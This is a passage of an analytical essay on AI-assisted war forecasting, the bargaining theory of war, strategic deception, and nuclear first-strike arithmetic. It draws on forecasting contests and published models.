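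The organisers asked for the probability of each possible death toll instead of a single best guess. A 1 percent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 percent chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first is a warning of a possible war.

They scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better. For each possible number of deaths, the calculation takes the forecast probability that the toll would not exceed that number and subtracts 1 if the toll did not exceed it, or 0 if it did. The score is the sum of the squared differences. A forecast that gives a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 101 scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 if nobody dies and 0.9² × 101 = 81.81 if 101 people die.

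When war is rare, knowing more barely improves this score. Suppose 101 people die in one place out of every 100 and nobody dies in the others. A forecaster who always predicts no deaths scores 1.01 on average (lower is better). One who correctly gives every place a 1 percent chance of 101 deaths scores 1.00. A third, who knows which half of the places are safe and gives the rest a 2 percent chance, scores 0.99. The third forecaster knows much more than the first but scores only 2 percent better.

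### Continuing wars and new ones

In the journal version of the same article, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) scored several simple rules that any useful system should beat. The table gives four of their country-level results.

| Rule | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.02 | 120.97 | 53.54 | 56.84 |
| Deaths stay at the last known monthly level | 9.48 | 131.02 | 678.96 | 158.16 |
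| Draw from the same country's last 12 months | 9.15 | 124.00 | 50.36 | 49.36 |
| Draw from any country's last 20 years | 22.46 | 120.25 | 52.72 | 56.17 |

In 2019, forecasts based only on where people had recently been dying could do more than twice as well as predicting no deaths anywhere, but in 2022 they did slightly worse. Nine of the ten largest errors from predicting no deaths were for months in Ethiopia or Ukraine, where the fighting grew far beyond its earlier level. The rule that assumed the deaths of October 2022 would continue did very badly in 2023, probably also because of Ethiopia, where the two sides in the northern war signed a truce in November 2022.

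The third rule, which the organisers call Conflictology, was very hard to beat. In February 2025, before the contest year had ended, PRIO reported that it led the rankings at both the country and the local level. The entry by Mittermaier's team was among the closest to it at the local level. In the team's own evaluation, its models nearly always beat simple rules, but by small margins. The simple rules did better in countries without violence, while the team's models did clearly better in countries with some violence. A simulation by the team suggested that the small differences in score reflected sizeable differences in quality, which we would expect because the score gives little reward for knowledge of rare events.

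These systems are much worse at predicting new outbreaks. In an earlier VIEWS contest, where entrants predicted changes in the number of deaths, most entries scored worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. Hegre and colleagues report that even sophisticated models failed to anticipate fighting that began in peaceful places. Some entries to the later contest could not have predicted an outbreak because they used only each country's own history of deaths.

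Mittermaier and colleagues explain that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will start. Poverty and weak government raise the risk of war, but they change too slowly to explain why one begins in March rather than the following year. The best data that change from month to month are usually about fighting itself. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) supports this. Its HydraNet model uses only patterns in past violence, yet it ranked violent places above peaceful ones more accurately than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used political and economic data.

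A record of recent fighting is therefore little help to a government worried about a first war with its neighbour. Better data on troop movements or negotiations could improve forecasts of such a war, but we can't tell from the contest's results by how much.

### Language models and professional forecasters

Language models can use information that does not fit in a table, such as a minister's speech or a report that a country is moving blood supplies to its border. They have recently become nearly as good as skilled people at short-term forecasting in general.

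The forecasting platform Metaculus compared AI bots with professional forecasters in a tournament from 7 January to 15 April 2026. It combined the forecasts of ten professionals and, separately, those of the best-performing bots, on 99 questions that both groups had answered. The bot team scored -1.25, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the bots were less accurate. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from -4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily be due to luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored -20.03. If the professionals gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question an 80 percent chance, a score of -20 would mean the bots gave it about 65 percent, and a score of -1.25 would mean they gave it about 79 percent.

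Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The bots were slightly behind on yes-or-no questions, with a score of -2.51, but ahead on numerical ones. Most questions about the start of a war are yes-or-no questions. Newer models have come out since the tournament, so the remaining gap may already have closed.

The questions ranged from Tesla's deliveries to geopolitics, and all resolved within a few months. A good average score across such questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare wars. In its instructions, Metaculus reminded its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, but a forecaster who follows it will tend to miss outbreaks of war.

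Past wars cannot easily fill the gap in the evidence, because a model's training data may include accounts of them. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes how an earlier test, built from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, became unsuitable for newer models whose training data included the answers. The paper's solution is to keep adding new questions. That works well for elections and share prices, but even a large test would include few new wars between states.

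### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose war breaks out in one of every 1,000 pairs of states each year, and a forecasting system flags 95 percent of the pairs that go to war and 5 percent of the pairs that stay at peace. Out of 100,000 pairs, it flags 95 of the 100 that go to war and 4,995 of the 99,900 that do not, so about 2 percent of its alarms are right. For half of them to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

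An alarm from this system still raises the estimated chance of war from 0.1 percent to 1.9 percent. That may justify asking an analyst to look more closely, but it would be a poor reason to mobilise an army. The system is far more useful for ruling wars out, since only about one in 19,000 of the pairs it does not flag will fight.

A system could also achieve these rates without using any information about why disputes turn into wars. Suppose 5,100 of the 100,000 pairs are in a serious dispute, including all 100 that will fight. A system that flagged every serious dispute would catch every war and wrongly flag about 5 percent of the peaceful pairs. But a government in a serious dispute usually knows it is in one. It wants to know whether its dispute will be among the 2 percent that end in war, and the system provides no information about that.

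### Gartzke's argument

Gartzke (1999) may help explain why this last step is so hard. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that if wars come from missing information, the ones that happen must be largely unpredictable. The error term is the part of a statistical model that contains whatever the known factors don't explain.

The argument starts from the fact that states bargain using what they know. If states A and B can both see that B is strong, A demands less, so B's strength changes the terms of the deal without causing a war. The same is true of anything else both can see. War happens when A misjudges the least that B will accept and demands too much. If a visible sign showed that A was about to make this mistake, A would see it too and lower its demand.

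In the basic example, A demands 0.7 when it thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, and war follows half the time. An observer with the same information as A can only put the risk of war at one half. Bluffing also makes war hard to predict, because a weak state that passes for a strong one will look strong to outside observers too. Gartzke compares war to changes in share prices, which are hard to predict because investors have already acted on what they could foresee. He concludes that researchers can identify states that will stay at peace, but will struggle to tell which of the states that could fight will do so.

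His original proof also predicted that states meeting the conditions for war would fight about half the time. Coletta and Gartzke (2003) corrected this in *Testing War in the Error Term*. In the earlier game, two players with even chances can fight over $100. If fighting costs A $20 and B's cost could be anything from zero to $50, A's best demand is $65. B fights if its cost is below $15, so the risk of war is 30 percent. If fighting cost A only $10, A would demand $70 and the risk would rise to 40 percent.

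Coletta and Gartzke point out that this correction makes the theory harder to test, because researchers rarely know what war would cost each side. It also leaves more room for forecasting. If the risk of war depends on costs that an observer can estimate, some crises are predictably more dangerous than others. IGCC estimates that the gravest crises lead to conflict much more often than less serious ones, which fits this weaker version of the argument better than the view that war breaks out at random.

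Gartzke also assumes that governments' beliefs are correct on average. If leaders tend to overrate their own armies, an outsider who knows this could predict some wars that the leaders do not expect. Gartzke accepts that an observer with information the governments lack could do the same. An AI system could have either advantage. But once the governments learned what it had found, they could adjust their demands and settle, and the remaining wars would be harder to predict. A system that helped prevent wars could therefore end up with a worse forecasting record.

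Commitment problems are the main objection to Gartzke's argument. If everyone can see that one state is growing stronger, a war can be predictable and still happen.

Gartzke replies that every war ends, and that the settlement that ends it must solve the commitment problem. States that could foresee that settlement could agree to it without fighting. If no settlement could solve the problem, they would have to fight until one of them could not continue, and the prospect of such a destructive war should usually deter them. He therefore expects wars of this kind to be rare and intense.

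The reply is weakest when fighting can change something that a treaty cannot. B can remove the threat without trusting A by destroying the factories behind A's growing strength. A peaceful deal could achieve the same thing only if A were willing to demolish the factories itself and B were sure that A had not built others in secret. Gartzke does not estimate what share of wars come from commitment problems, so his assumption that they are rare is a weak basis for saying that most wars are unpredictable.

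### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 shows how little a correct forecast may change. In early November 2021, President Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow to warn the Kremlin against an attack. On 3 December, the Washington Post reported an American intelligence assessment that Russia planned to attack on several fronts as soon as early 2022, with up to 175,000 troops.

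The American and British governments then released unusually specific intelligence. In January, Britain accused Moscow of planning to install a friendly leader in Kyiv. In February, American officials described a Russian plan to film a fake attack as a pretext for war. On 17 February, the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the UN Security Council to expect a manufactured pretext, then missiles, bombs and cyberattacks, followed by an advance on targets that included Kyiv. Russia denied that it would invade.

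The warnings rested on intelligence about Russia's actual preparations and plans, so they had little in common with a statistical forecast. Russia's leaders learned little from them except that their plans had leaked. Knowing that the war would go badly might have changed their minds, but American officials could hardly have told them this, since many of those officials also expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

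A forecast that a war will happen can affect bargaining very differently from a forecast of its outcome. Suppose A thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, but the true figure, which B knows, is 40 percent. Each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting. A will then accept no less than 80 percent of the prize, and B will concede no more than 50 percent, so they cannot agree on a deal. A public forecast that A is about to attack would not change A's minimum or B's maximum. A forecast of the outcome would make a deal possible if A believed it and lowered its estimate below 60 percent.

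A better forecast of a war's toll can still lead to a wrong forecast of whether the war will start, as French judgements before the invasion of Ukraine show. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of the defence staff, told Le Monde in March 2022 that the Americans had been right about the attack. French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would take such a heavy toll on Russia that it would choose another option. The French were closer to the truth about the toll, but they wrongly assumed that the Kremlin saw it the same way.

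A warning can still prevent a war if it leads others to make the attack less attractive. Western governments threatened Russia with severe sanctions, but in December 2021 Biden ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. Russia evidently thought it could bear the sanctions. It had also demanded limits on NATO that the alliance would not accept, and the warnings did not make those demands easier to meet.

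Russia might have attacked even with a good estimate of Ukraine's strength. If Moscow feared that Ukraine would grow stronger and move permanently out of its reach, a commitment problem partly caused the war. A reader commenting on *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* also argues that a dictator may start a war to weaken opposition at home and may gain from it even if the country loses. An accurate forecast would not deter such a leader.

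### How publishing a forecast can change the event

The warnings of 2022 did not prevent the war, but they gave allied governments time to prepare sanctions and made staged incidents less likely to convince anyone abroad. But in late January, President Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy.

In a bargaining crisis, publishing a forecast can make it false. Suppose that, in the basic example, a machine has secretly detected that B is strong. It can predict that A will demand 0.7 and that war will follow. If A reads this prediction and believes it, A learns that B is strong and demands 0.4, so there is no war. If the published prediction is instead peace, A may conclude that B is weak and demand 0.7, which leads to war. A conditional forecast, that B will accept 0.4 but fight over 0.7, stays true whatever A demands and is more useful to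 a negotiator.

A forecast can also help cause the war it predicts. Suppose B's payoff is 0.5 if nobody attacks, 0.45 if B attacks first and 0.25 if A attacks first. B prefers to wait as long as it thinks the chance of an attack by A is below 20 percent. If a trusted service publishes an estimate of 30 percent, B will attack. A can read the same estimate and see that B now has a reason to attack, which gives A a reason to attack first. A war could start this way even if A had no plan to attack when the forecast was published.

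Misunderstanding the rare-event problem would make this more likely. If an alarm is right 2 percent of the time, B should wait, but a leader who thought it meant a 95 percent chance of attack would strike at once.

All these effects depend on whether governments trust the forecast. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* suggests that states may run their own national services and hold on to conflicting evidence. A government would then have good reason to suspect that a rival had published a forecast to gain an advantage. In 2022, Russia dismissed US warnings as propaganda, and some US allies also doubted them.

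If governments act on forecasts, it becomes hard to tell how accurate the forecasts were. Suppose a system gives each of ten crises a 60 percent chance of war, and six would have ended in war without intervention. If governments use the warnings to prevent three of those wars, only three happen, and the system's estimates appear to have been twice too high. In February 2022, American officials told allies that Russia might attack on the 16th. When that day passed without an attack, nobody outside Moscow could tell whether the date had been wrong or whether Russia had changed its plans because the date was public.

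There is little evidence on what governments do with statistical forecasts. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual project report, the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS for internal planning, but the VIEWS team rarely learns how because of political sensitivities. One exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that aims to build the forecasts into rules for making decisions. Researchers could then see what each forecast changed. But the project is meant to get money to places where conflict threatens food supplies, so it would not show whether a forecast can stop a war.

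## Would states still hide and deceive?

Governments react to closer surveillance by a rival, just as they react to published forecasts. A policy brief from IGCC (2011) quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera: "Anything that makes the world more transparent will reduce the risk of war." But a state that expects its rival to have better sensors can put more effort into fooling them. Several formal models explain why a state would keep secrets even when secrecy may cause a war. AI would weaken some of these reasons much more than others.

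### Secrets that states create

The basic example does not explain why A cannot see B's strength. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) examines where such secrets come from. In its models, two states begin with no private information. Each invests in its forces, then they bargain, and if they fail to agree, the outcome of the war depends on what each has built. Meirowitz and Sartori show that states have reason to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

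*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) explains why war can occur when neither state can see whether the other has armed. If both expected to arm and then always settle peacefully, each would secretly save the money, because the other would settle anyway. If both expected to stay unarmed, each would secretly arm and force the other to give way. So each state arms some of the time, its rival cannot tell when, and two armed states sometimes fight.

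Suppose that, in their model, war destroys a fifth of a prize worth 1 and arming costs 0.06. An armed state beats an unarmed one three times in four, and equally armed states have even odds. An armed state demands 0.6, which is what it would get on average by fighting an unarmed rival. An unarmed state asks for 0.4, and two unarmed states split the prize equally.

| | Rival is armed (40%) | Rival is unarmed (60%) | Average after paying for arms |
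|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | War, worth 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| Stay unarmed | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

When each state arms 40 percent of the time, arming and not arming are equally good for each, so neither can work out what the other has done. War happens when both have armed, which is 16 percent of the time.

Governments don't literally choose their armaments at random. Meirowitz and colleagues point out that the 40 percent could instead be the chance that a weapons programme succeeds. A rival could then know exactly how much a state had spent and still not know how strong it was. This may often be true of military AI, because its quality is hard to judge from outside.

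If AI let each state see the other's arms before they bargained, two armed states would see that they were evenly matched and split the prize instead of fighting. But arming would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so both would always arm. The risk of war would fall to zero, but each state would get 0.5 - 0.06 = 0.44, less than the 0.46 it got under secrecy. Both governments might therefore oppose a monitoring system that would keep the peace. Other numbers could give a different result, and Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether spying or inspections would generally lead to more arming or less.

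Sharing information can backfire. In one model, direct talks before bargaining make war less likely for any given level of arming, but this makes being armed less dangerous, so states arm more often. In an example where talks let two armed states avoid war one time in five, the chance that each state arms rises from 40 to 50 percent, and the risk of war rises from 16 to 20 percent. A mediator who controls what each side learns does better than direct talks, because she can sometimes keep a strong state from finding out that its rival is weak. This reduces the benefit of being strong or pretending to be.

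The argument holds when states arm at least partly in secret and have no reliable way to reveal what they have, even if a rival knows something about their strength. But Meirowitz and Sartori also studied a version in which states can reveal their forces perfectly, and according to David Lindsey's *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (2015), they found that this leads to peace. Very good sensors, or a trusted form of proof, might therefore overcome this reason for secrecy.

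### Hiding strength to win by surprise

By late November 1950, China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea, but American commanders thought they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". The United Nations forces launched an offensive meant to end the war by Christmas, and a mass Chinese counter-attack defeated it. China's secrecy is puzzling because it wanted to stop the Americans from unifying Korea, and revealing its army might have deterred them.

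*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) explains this with a model in which a strong state has two incompatible aims. It wants its rival to think it is strong during negotiations, so that the rival concedes more, but to think it is weak if war comes, so that the rival prepares too little.

Suppose A knows its own strength, while B thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak. A makes a demand. If B refuses, they fight, which reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. B can mobilise extra forces before fighting, but this lowers B's payoff by a further 0.1. The table gives A's chance of winning.

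| | B does not mobilise | B mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| Strong A | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Weak A | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Mobilising is worthwhile for B only against a strong A. A strong A can reveal itself by demanding 0.75, but B must refuse most such demands, or a weak A would make them too. In one equilibrium of the model, B refuses 88 percent of the time and mobilises, and the strong A gets 0.57 on average. The strong A can instead demand 0.39, as a weak A would. B accepts this 60 percent of the time and otherwise fights without mobilising. Because this also gives the strong A 0.57 on average, it sometimes makes the smaller demand, in this example a quarter of the time.

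A strong A that feigns weakness here hopes B will refuse its small demand, because A gets only 0.39 if B accepts, while even a war against a mobilised B would be worth 0.55. A strong state hopes for refusal only when the small demand is worth less to it than fighting a prepared enemy. With other numbers, B always accepts the small demand, and feigning weakness leads to peace.

The model also requires that B can respond to a strong enemy in a way that would be wasteful against a weak one. When mobilising is expensive, B is slower to do it and feints become more common. Feints are rarer when surprise gives a larger advantage, because B then mobilises as a precaution. Slantchev suggests that the same logic could explain secret defensive alliances. An enemy that doesn't know about an alliance can't be deterred by it, but it also won't prepare to fight the ally.

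Lindsey notes that this model too would have no risk of war if states could reveal their strength credibly and with little loss. In the example, B would accept a demand of 0.75 from an A that had proved its strength, which is much better for A than 0.57. Accurate sensors would therefore help a strong A if B trusted them. China's position in 1950 was harder, because American aircraft could have bombed any troops that China revealed.

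### When a state could prove its strength but prefers not to

Soldiers have often found easy ways to prove their strength. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Union garrison of about 1,200 men at Munfordville, Kentucky, refused several Confederate demands to surrender. Its commander, John Wilder, suspected a bluff. A Confederate general then let him ride along the Confederate lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle.

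Lindsey argues that a state may gain more from keeping its plans secret than from a better peace deal, because an enemy who doesn't know those plans may defend the wrong place. This holds even if the state could prove its strength at no cost and both sides know the overall balance of forces.

Suppose B is thinking of attacking A. B has an obvious plan, which succeeds with probability 0.4 if A prepares for something else and 0.2 if A prepares for it. B also has an alternative plan, and only B knows how good it is. If B reveals how good it is, the two sides settle in the middle of the bargaining range.

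| B's alternative plan | How likely A thinks this is | Chance of success if it surprises A | Chance of success if A is ready for it | What B gets by revealing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the obvious one | 10% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Equally good | 30% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Worse | 60% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If each side loses 0.06 by going to war, A prepares for the obvious plan 70 percent of the time and for the alternative 30 percent. When B has the better plan, it gets 0.62 on average by attacking but only 0.4 by proving its strength and settling, so it keeps its secret and fights.

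B may also fight when its alternative plan is poor. It uses the obvious plan and hopes that A has moved its defences to meet an attack that B could not carry out well. Attacking gives this weak B 0.2 on average, the same as revealing its weakness, and it attacks a third of the time. War therefore breaks out 30 percent of the time, and in two thirds of these wars B has the worst alternative plan. In the standard model, a state that overestimates its rival only concedes too much, but here it can also defend the wrong place and so invite an attack.

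A could prevent all these wars by offering B 0.31 at the start. But A would then get 0.681 on average, slightly less than the 0.692 it gets by making no serious offer. A risks war because B will probably turn out to have little and settle for less.

This result does not hold if war would be very damaging, because every type of B then reveals its plan, or if A thinks a strong B is likely enough, because A then makes the generous offer. The value of surprise also has to be moderate. If surprise is worth little, B prefers to settle, and if it is worth a great deal, A makes concessions to avoid the danger.

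Lindsey's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraqi and American planners broadly agreed about what a direct assault on Kuwait would involve, and the Americans expected about 10,000 casualties. They expected their secret alternative, a sweep through the desert to the west, to reduce casualties to between 3,000 and 5,000. Iraq kept more than 80,000 soldiers along the beaches. Most of the satellite navigation receivers the Americans used were commercial models. American officials could have shown Iraq that armoured vehicles could cross the desert, but doing so would have ruined the plan.

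The outbreak of the Seven Years' War in 1756 is his example of overestimation. Britain wrongly believed that France could invade across the English Channel, so it kept ships and troops at home. France encouraged the mistake and seized the weakly defended Mediterranean island of Minorca.

These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. We can't know whether Iraq would have left Kuwait if it had understood the American plan. Still, a survey by Barton Whaley, which Lindsey cites, suggests that this kind of secrecy is common. Whaley examined 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968, and in nearly three quarters of them the surprise concerned the place or direction of the attack.

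An AI system that counted every tank correctly would not remove this cause of war, since both sides in Lindsey's model already know the overall military balance. The system would also have to work out the enemy's plan, for example from where its supplies are. It might do better at suggesting plans that the defender had overlooked, such as an attack through desert thought to be impassable. The attacker would then look for a different plan, possibly with its own AI.

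### States that choose not to know

Better intelligence helps only a government that wants it. In *Essays on Information and Conflict* (2016), Lindsey shows that a government can gain from refusing even free information. A state that does not know it would lose a war can make threats that a better-informed state could not.

Suppose an attacker thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning a short war, a 10 percent chance of losing one, and a 20 percent chance of ending up in a long war that is ruinous for both sides. It gains from fighting only in the first case. If it learns which case it is in, and the defender knows that it has, the defender concedes in the first case and resists in the others. War never occurs, and the attacker gets its way 70 percent of the time.

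If the attacker stays ignorant, the defender also has to concede when the war would be long, because the attacker might fight by mistake. The defender resists whenever it would win a short war, and sometimes bluffs when it would lose one. With suitable payoffs, the attacker now gets its way without fighting 80 percent of the time, with a 10 percent chance of war, so it prefers to stay ignorant.

An attacker benefits from avoiding further information only if it is already optimistic about war. A pessimistic attacker cannot make a credible threat, so it has nothing to lose by learning more. Governments therefore have a reason to stop investigating when their first reports suggest that war would go well.

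Lindsey illustrates the advantage of ignorance with the North Korean nuclear crisis of 1994. American officials were sure that North Korea would lose a war, but they feared that its leaders didn't know this. The United States agreed to a deal that included two nuclear reactors worth roughly $4 billion to $5 billion. Lindsey also argues that, before invading Iraq in 2003, the Bush administration chose not to gather important further information in the hope of forcing regime change without a war. Overconfidence could explain much of this behaviour, so the Iraq case is weaker evidence of a deliberate strategy.

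Cheap AI analysis could make claims of this kind of ignorance less convincing. In the model, the defender stops conceding if it thinks the attacker has probably learned the truth in secret. A government known to have an excellent forecasting system would struggle to convince others it had never asked the system about the war. But it could still restrict the system's data or ignore its forecasts, as leaders already do with intelligence agencies.

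### How AI changes finding and hiding

States already use simple physical deceptions. Meirowitz and colleagues mention that the Soviets paraded fake missiles and that Serbians displayed cardboard tanks during NATO-led air strikes. AI also lets a deceiver produce convincing fake text, voices and images in large numbers.

Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (August 2026) reports that American officials are already worried about AI-enabled deception. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, and that his staff had made fakes that most outsiders probably couldn't have detected. A military counter-intelligence official said that "AI has made deception scalable" and expected it to weaken confidence in all intelligence gathering.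 Officials also worried that hostile AI agents would break into intelligence systems and alter the data.

These are officials' judgements rather than measurements, and much of their concern was about propaganda. Fooling the public with a fake video is easier than making a nonexistent armoured division appear in satellite images. But a loss of trust can matter even when most of the evidence is genuine, as a change to the basic example shows.

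Suppose A's sensors always recognise a strong B, but a weak B can sometimes make itself look strong. A starts out thinking the two are equally likely. If the deception works half the time, a report that B is strong is right two times in three. A then makes the safe demand of 0.4 and avoids war, although it concedes more than it needs to when a weak B fools it. If the deception works 80 percent of the time, the report is right only 56 percent of the time. A then ignores it and demands 0.7, so a strong B, which has deceived nobody, goes to war.

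| How often a weak B's deception works | How often a report of strength is right | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 67% | 0 |
| 80% | 56% | 0.5 |
| Always | 50% | 0.5 |

The risk of war jumps once the deception works more than two thirds of the time. So AI could make fakes much better without causing any wars, and then another small improvement could make true reports useless. If A had started out cautious, distrust would be less dangerous, because A would keep making the safe demand.

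Deception by a strong B is more dangerous, because underestimating B leads to war. Slantchev and Lindsey both describe reasons for strong states to hide their strength, so we can't assume that most deception will come from weak states exaggerating theirs.

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues more broadly in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may thicken the fog of war instead of lifting it, partly because it can help states deceive as well as analyze. A state that knows roughly how its rival's systems interpret data can look for ways to mislead them. Geist focuses mainly on nuclear strategy, where states have an especially strong reason to hide weapons that must survive an attack.

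The main argument that deception would fail is that a deceiver has to fool every sensor at once. An intelligence official told Defense One that new systems combine dozens or even thousands of sources and update every 15 minutes. Bradley said closely coordinated intelligence helped American forces rescue a pilot shot down behind enemy lines in April 2026.

Suppose state B has 10 real launchers and 40 decoys, and each of state A's sensors misidentifies half of the decoys as launchers. With one sensor, A sees 30 possible launchers. If A cross-checks three sensors whose errors are independent, only five decoys pass as launchers on all three, and A sees 15. To keep 20 false targets on A's map, B would need 160 decoys, which makes this kind of deception four times as expensive.

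That calculation fails if the sensors share a weakness. Three systems trained on similar images could all mistake the same 20 decoys for launchers, and the extra two would give A only false confidence. An intruder could also bypass all the sensors at once by altering the database that combines their reports. And cross-checking is better at exposing fakes than at finding what no sensor can detect, such as a plan that only a few commanders have discussed.

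AI will probably expose some kinds of secrets more than others. Faking or hiding a large army should become harder, because an army has to eat, move and communicate, and each activity gives a rival another way to check. Plans, software and political intentions leave fewer independent traces, so a deceiver has less to fake. AI could therefore reveal the overall balance of forces without removing the uncertainty about plans that Lindsey's model depends on.

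### Would prediction mainly prevent wars with small powers?

*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* argues that AI's effect on private information would make wars between great and small powers less likely but would hardly change the risk of war between two great powers. It assumes that great powers gain a lot from prediction and small powers gain nothing. Great powers would still have an incentive to create new uncertainty, and military strength is hard to predict but easy to misrepresent. The post also suggests that small powers may be less able to avoid being predicted by varying their behaviour.

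The assumption about small powers looks doubtful now that private firms such as MizarVision offer surveillance. A small country could buy good intelligence on a great power's forces, or get it from an ally, as Ukraine has.

Even if only the great power has the technology, the effect depends on how that power behaves. As the spy-report example showed, a fairly accurate report can make a cautious state bolder. And if the small power doesn't know how much its rival has learned, it may keep bluffing and end up in the kind of war Chadefaux describes.

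Small powers also have a lot to lose by becoming predictable. Lindsey cites research by Ivan Arreguín-Toft on wars between unequal opponents, which found that the stronger side tends to win when the two sides' strategies match, and the weaker side when they differ. A small power will therefore try hard to keep its plans secret. If it fails, the great power may find it easier to attack, as the post acknowledges. Prediction could then reduce wars caused by misjudgement while making conquest more attractive.

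Lindsey's model gives some support to the claim about great powers, though for a different reason. In the model, hidden plans do not cause wars when fighting is costly enough, and a war between two nuclear powers could be extremely costly. If secrecy causes few such wars, AI can't prevent many of them by exposing hidden plans. But Early and Gartzke's satellite evidence counts against the claim, because the effect was strongest when both states had satellites, although nuclear weapons could also explain that.

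The Korean War is a reason to think better intelligence could make a significant difference even between large states. In 1950 China had no nuclear weapons, but it was strong enough to drive back an American-led army. Its surprise attack depended on hiding hundreds of thousands of soldiers from aerial reconnaissance, which would be far harder today. If American commanders had seen those soldiers in time, they might have stopped well short of the Chinese border or bombed the Chinese army before it could attack.

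## Can seeing a rival's forces tempt a first strike?

Finding a hidden force can tempt a state to attack it first, as it might have tempted American commanders in Korea. The temptation is far more dangerous when the force is nuclear. A state deters a nuclear attack by making its rival expect that some of its weapons, called its second-strike force, will survive and strike back. Thick concrete helps missiles in underground silos survive a disarming strike, which is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive mainly because the enemy does not know where they are. This secrecy helps keep the peace, so a machine that could find them could make war more likely.

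A secure second-strike force also changes what rivals need to know about each other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explain that once two states can each devastate the other, the one with more weapons does not necessarily prevail. The outcome depends more on which state cares more about the dispute and will run a higher risk of nuclear war. In the bargaining model's terms, resolve matters more than strength. AI is better at measuring strength than resolve, so it can help less when both states have secure second-strike forces.

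### Counting weapons and locating them

Knowing how many weapons a rival has mainly helps bargaining. If A knows that B has 200 nuclear weapons, A can see how ruinous a war would be and moderate its demands. B usually wants A to know this, because the weapons can't deter A if A doesn't know about them. But knowing where the weapons are mainly helps an attacker. A learns little more about the harm B could do from their locations, unless A is considering destroying them first.

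One satellite picture can provide both a count of launchers and their locations, but the locations go out of date much sooner. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead arrives half an hour after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen. If one warhead destroys every launcher within 3 kilometres of the explosion, A needs at least 45 warheads to cover the whole area, or at least five if the delay falls to 10 minutes. Both figures are lower if launchers keep to roads, because they can reach fewer places, but doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in. Winter-Levy and Lalwani list faster driving among the simple ways to protect mobile missiles.

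A system that photographed B's bases once a day could inform bargaining without making a disarming strike much easier, because B's mobile forces could move before the strike. AI weakens this protection by shortening the time between taking a picture and acting on it. Silos never had this protection because they can't move, so a picture used to count them also shows where to strike.

### How many of 200 weapons would survive?

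Suppose B keeps 200 nuclear weapons in separate places and A attacks them all at once. If A has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, an average of 20 survive, and at 99 percent the average falls to two. If the attempts are independent, so that failing against one weapon doesn't make failure against the others any more or less likely, the chance that none survives at 99 percent is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13 percent.

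| Chance of finding and destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

To have a 95 percent chance of destroying every weapon, A would have to succeed against each one about 99.97 percent of the time. Larger arsenals are harder to destroy completely. With a 99 percent success rate per weapon, A would have a 61 percent chance of destroying all of a 50-weapon arsenal but less than a 2 percent chance of destroying all of a 400-weapon one.

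The attempts would probably not be independent. B's launchers are likely to share the same camouflage, routines and radios, so the same method may find most of them and the same trick may hide many. Suppose A's tracking has a 90 percent chance of working perfectly and a 10 percent chance of being defeated by some trick, in which case A destroys only 90 percent of the weapons. On average, A still destroys 99 percent and two weapons survive, but A now has a 90 percent chance of destroying everything and a 10 percent chance of facing about 20 survivors.

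Submarines have a similar effect because each carries many weapons. If B's 200 weapons were on ten submarines, and A had a 99 percent chance of sinking each one, A would have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. If one submarine escaped, B would still have 20 weapons. The first explosions would also help B by warning the crews of any weapons A had not yet hit.

A could also try to shoot down whatever B launched in return. If A's missile defences stopped 80 percent of the surviving missiles, again assuming independence, the chance that nothing got through would rise from 13 to 67 percent. Defences that could never stop a full attack might therefore be good enough after a disarming strike. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that decoys are often much cheaper to build than interceptors, and that a state could also deliver a weapon by undersea drone or smuggle it in.

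### Why two survivors may be enough to deter

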